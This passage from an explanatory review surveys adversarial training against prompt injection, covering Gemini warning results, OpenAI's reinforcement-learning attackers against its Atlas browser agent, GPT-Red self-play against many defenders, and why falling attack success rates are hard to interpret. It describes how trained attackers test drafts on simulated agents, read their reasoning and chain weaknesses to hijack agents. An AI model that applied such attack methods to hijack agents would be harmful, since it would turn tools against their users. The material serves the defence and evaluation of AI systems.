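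Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, and Shi and colleagues think this made readable attacks harder to stop. They found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Adversarial training may therefore have helped more than the table shows, but comparing only two models can't separate its effect from that of greater capability.

Adding a written warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar setting from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this setting came from the warning, not the training.

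### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack a browser agent. The attacker can test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft before submitting it. After it found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all users. The post covers only this cycle, gives no attack success rates from before or after the update and doesn't mention retesting old attacks. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely to ever be fully solved.

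Much more detail is available about its successor, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it in self-play against many defenders at once, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. In each iteration, the attacker gets a scenario, a harmful goal and one of the defenders. It tests drafts on that defender and then submits a final attack, which gets no reward if it breaks the scenario's rules. The defender is rewarded for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.

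The many defenders were partly meant to keep attacks varied. In early runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Attackers that trained against a frozen defender were also more prone to collapse, and did worse against unfamiliar models. With nine different frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model didn't always work on the other eight. Tava's attacker narrowed against a single frozen defender, so using several different defenders may matter more than using one that learns. The transfer result is only indirect evidence of variety, because an attacker with one narrow attack for each defender would produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks within a single scenario also varied, but they judged this by inspection.

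They also tested saved attackers against saved defenders from a smaller self-play run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the defenders, old and new. This looks more like a race than a cycle, at least over the length of that run, because in the invented cycle from the guard-model experiments, attacker 3 did badly against guard 2. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily and ended higher than it did with frozen attackers. *FORK* found a less favourable result for a learning attacker when the guardrail faced only the latest attacker.

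OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the accompanying post, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). The post reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attacks discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time, but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss of general abilities and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

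These figures are impressive, but GPT-Red had finished training, against models up to GPT-5.5, before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red can still refine its attacks on the new model during a test, but its weights haven't been trained to exploit that model's weaknesses. In the invented race, each retrained guard likewise looked much stronger until the next attacker had trained against it. Wallace and colleagues report no results from the equivalent test, which would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6.

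Harder tests also gave lower figures. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, although labelling errors account for some of the failures. They describe robustness as far from solved, and according to the post, further self-play training has kept revealing new threats to existing models.

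### Why a falling attack rate isn't convergence

The reports show that new kinds of attack keep appearing after a defence has been retrained. One confirmed attack is enough to show this, even if companies publish selectively. Classifier training also could not fix some of the weaknesses. Both Anthropic papers describe classifiers where faults in the surrounding software let harmful text through. OpenAI reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compromised its agent by combining several weaknesses, using methods from both machine learning and ordinary computer security. Developers therefore have to plan for continuous maintenance, however the training turns out.

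A falling success rate is harder to interpret, because it depends on who attacks as well as on the defence. Suppose skilled attackers find ten vulnerabilities in 500,000 queries, a rate of 20 per million. If a higher bounty then attracts beginners who send another 500,000 queries and find nothing, the overall rate halves to 10 per million although the classifier hasn't changed. Anthropic excludes users whose queries the classifiers rarely block, which removes people who aren't really attacking but keeps unskilled attackers. A flat rate would be no easier to interpret, because attackers might have run out of ideas or moved on to a product that is easier to break.

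The defence also changes in several ways at once. Between Anthropic's first and last systems, the classifiers' underlying models, the text they read and the chat model they protect all changed. OpenAI's releases differ in general ability as well as in adversarial training. Nobody can hold a deployed product's attackers constant to test for an equilibrium, and the company has commercial reasons to keep changing the model.

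Companies also choose which tests to publish and when. A developer whose new model had become easier to attack would have less reason to publish the result, so published trends probably look smoother than the full record. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an outside test, counted 620 harmful replies from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from the later Fable 5.1, although it tried only half as many families of attack on the later model. It concludes that robustness sometimes rises and sometimes falls between versions.
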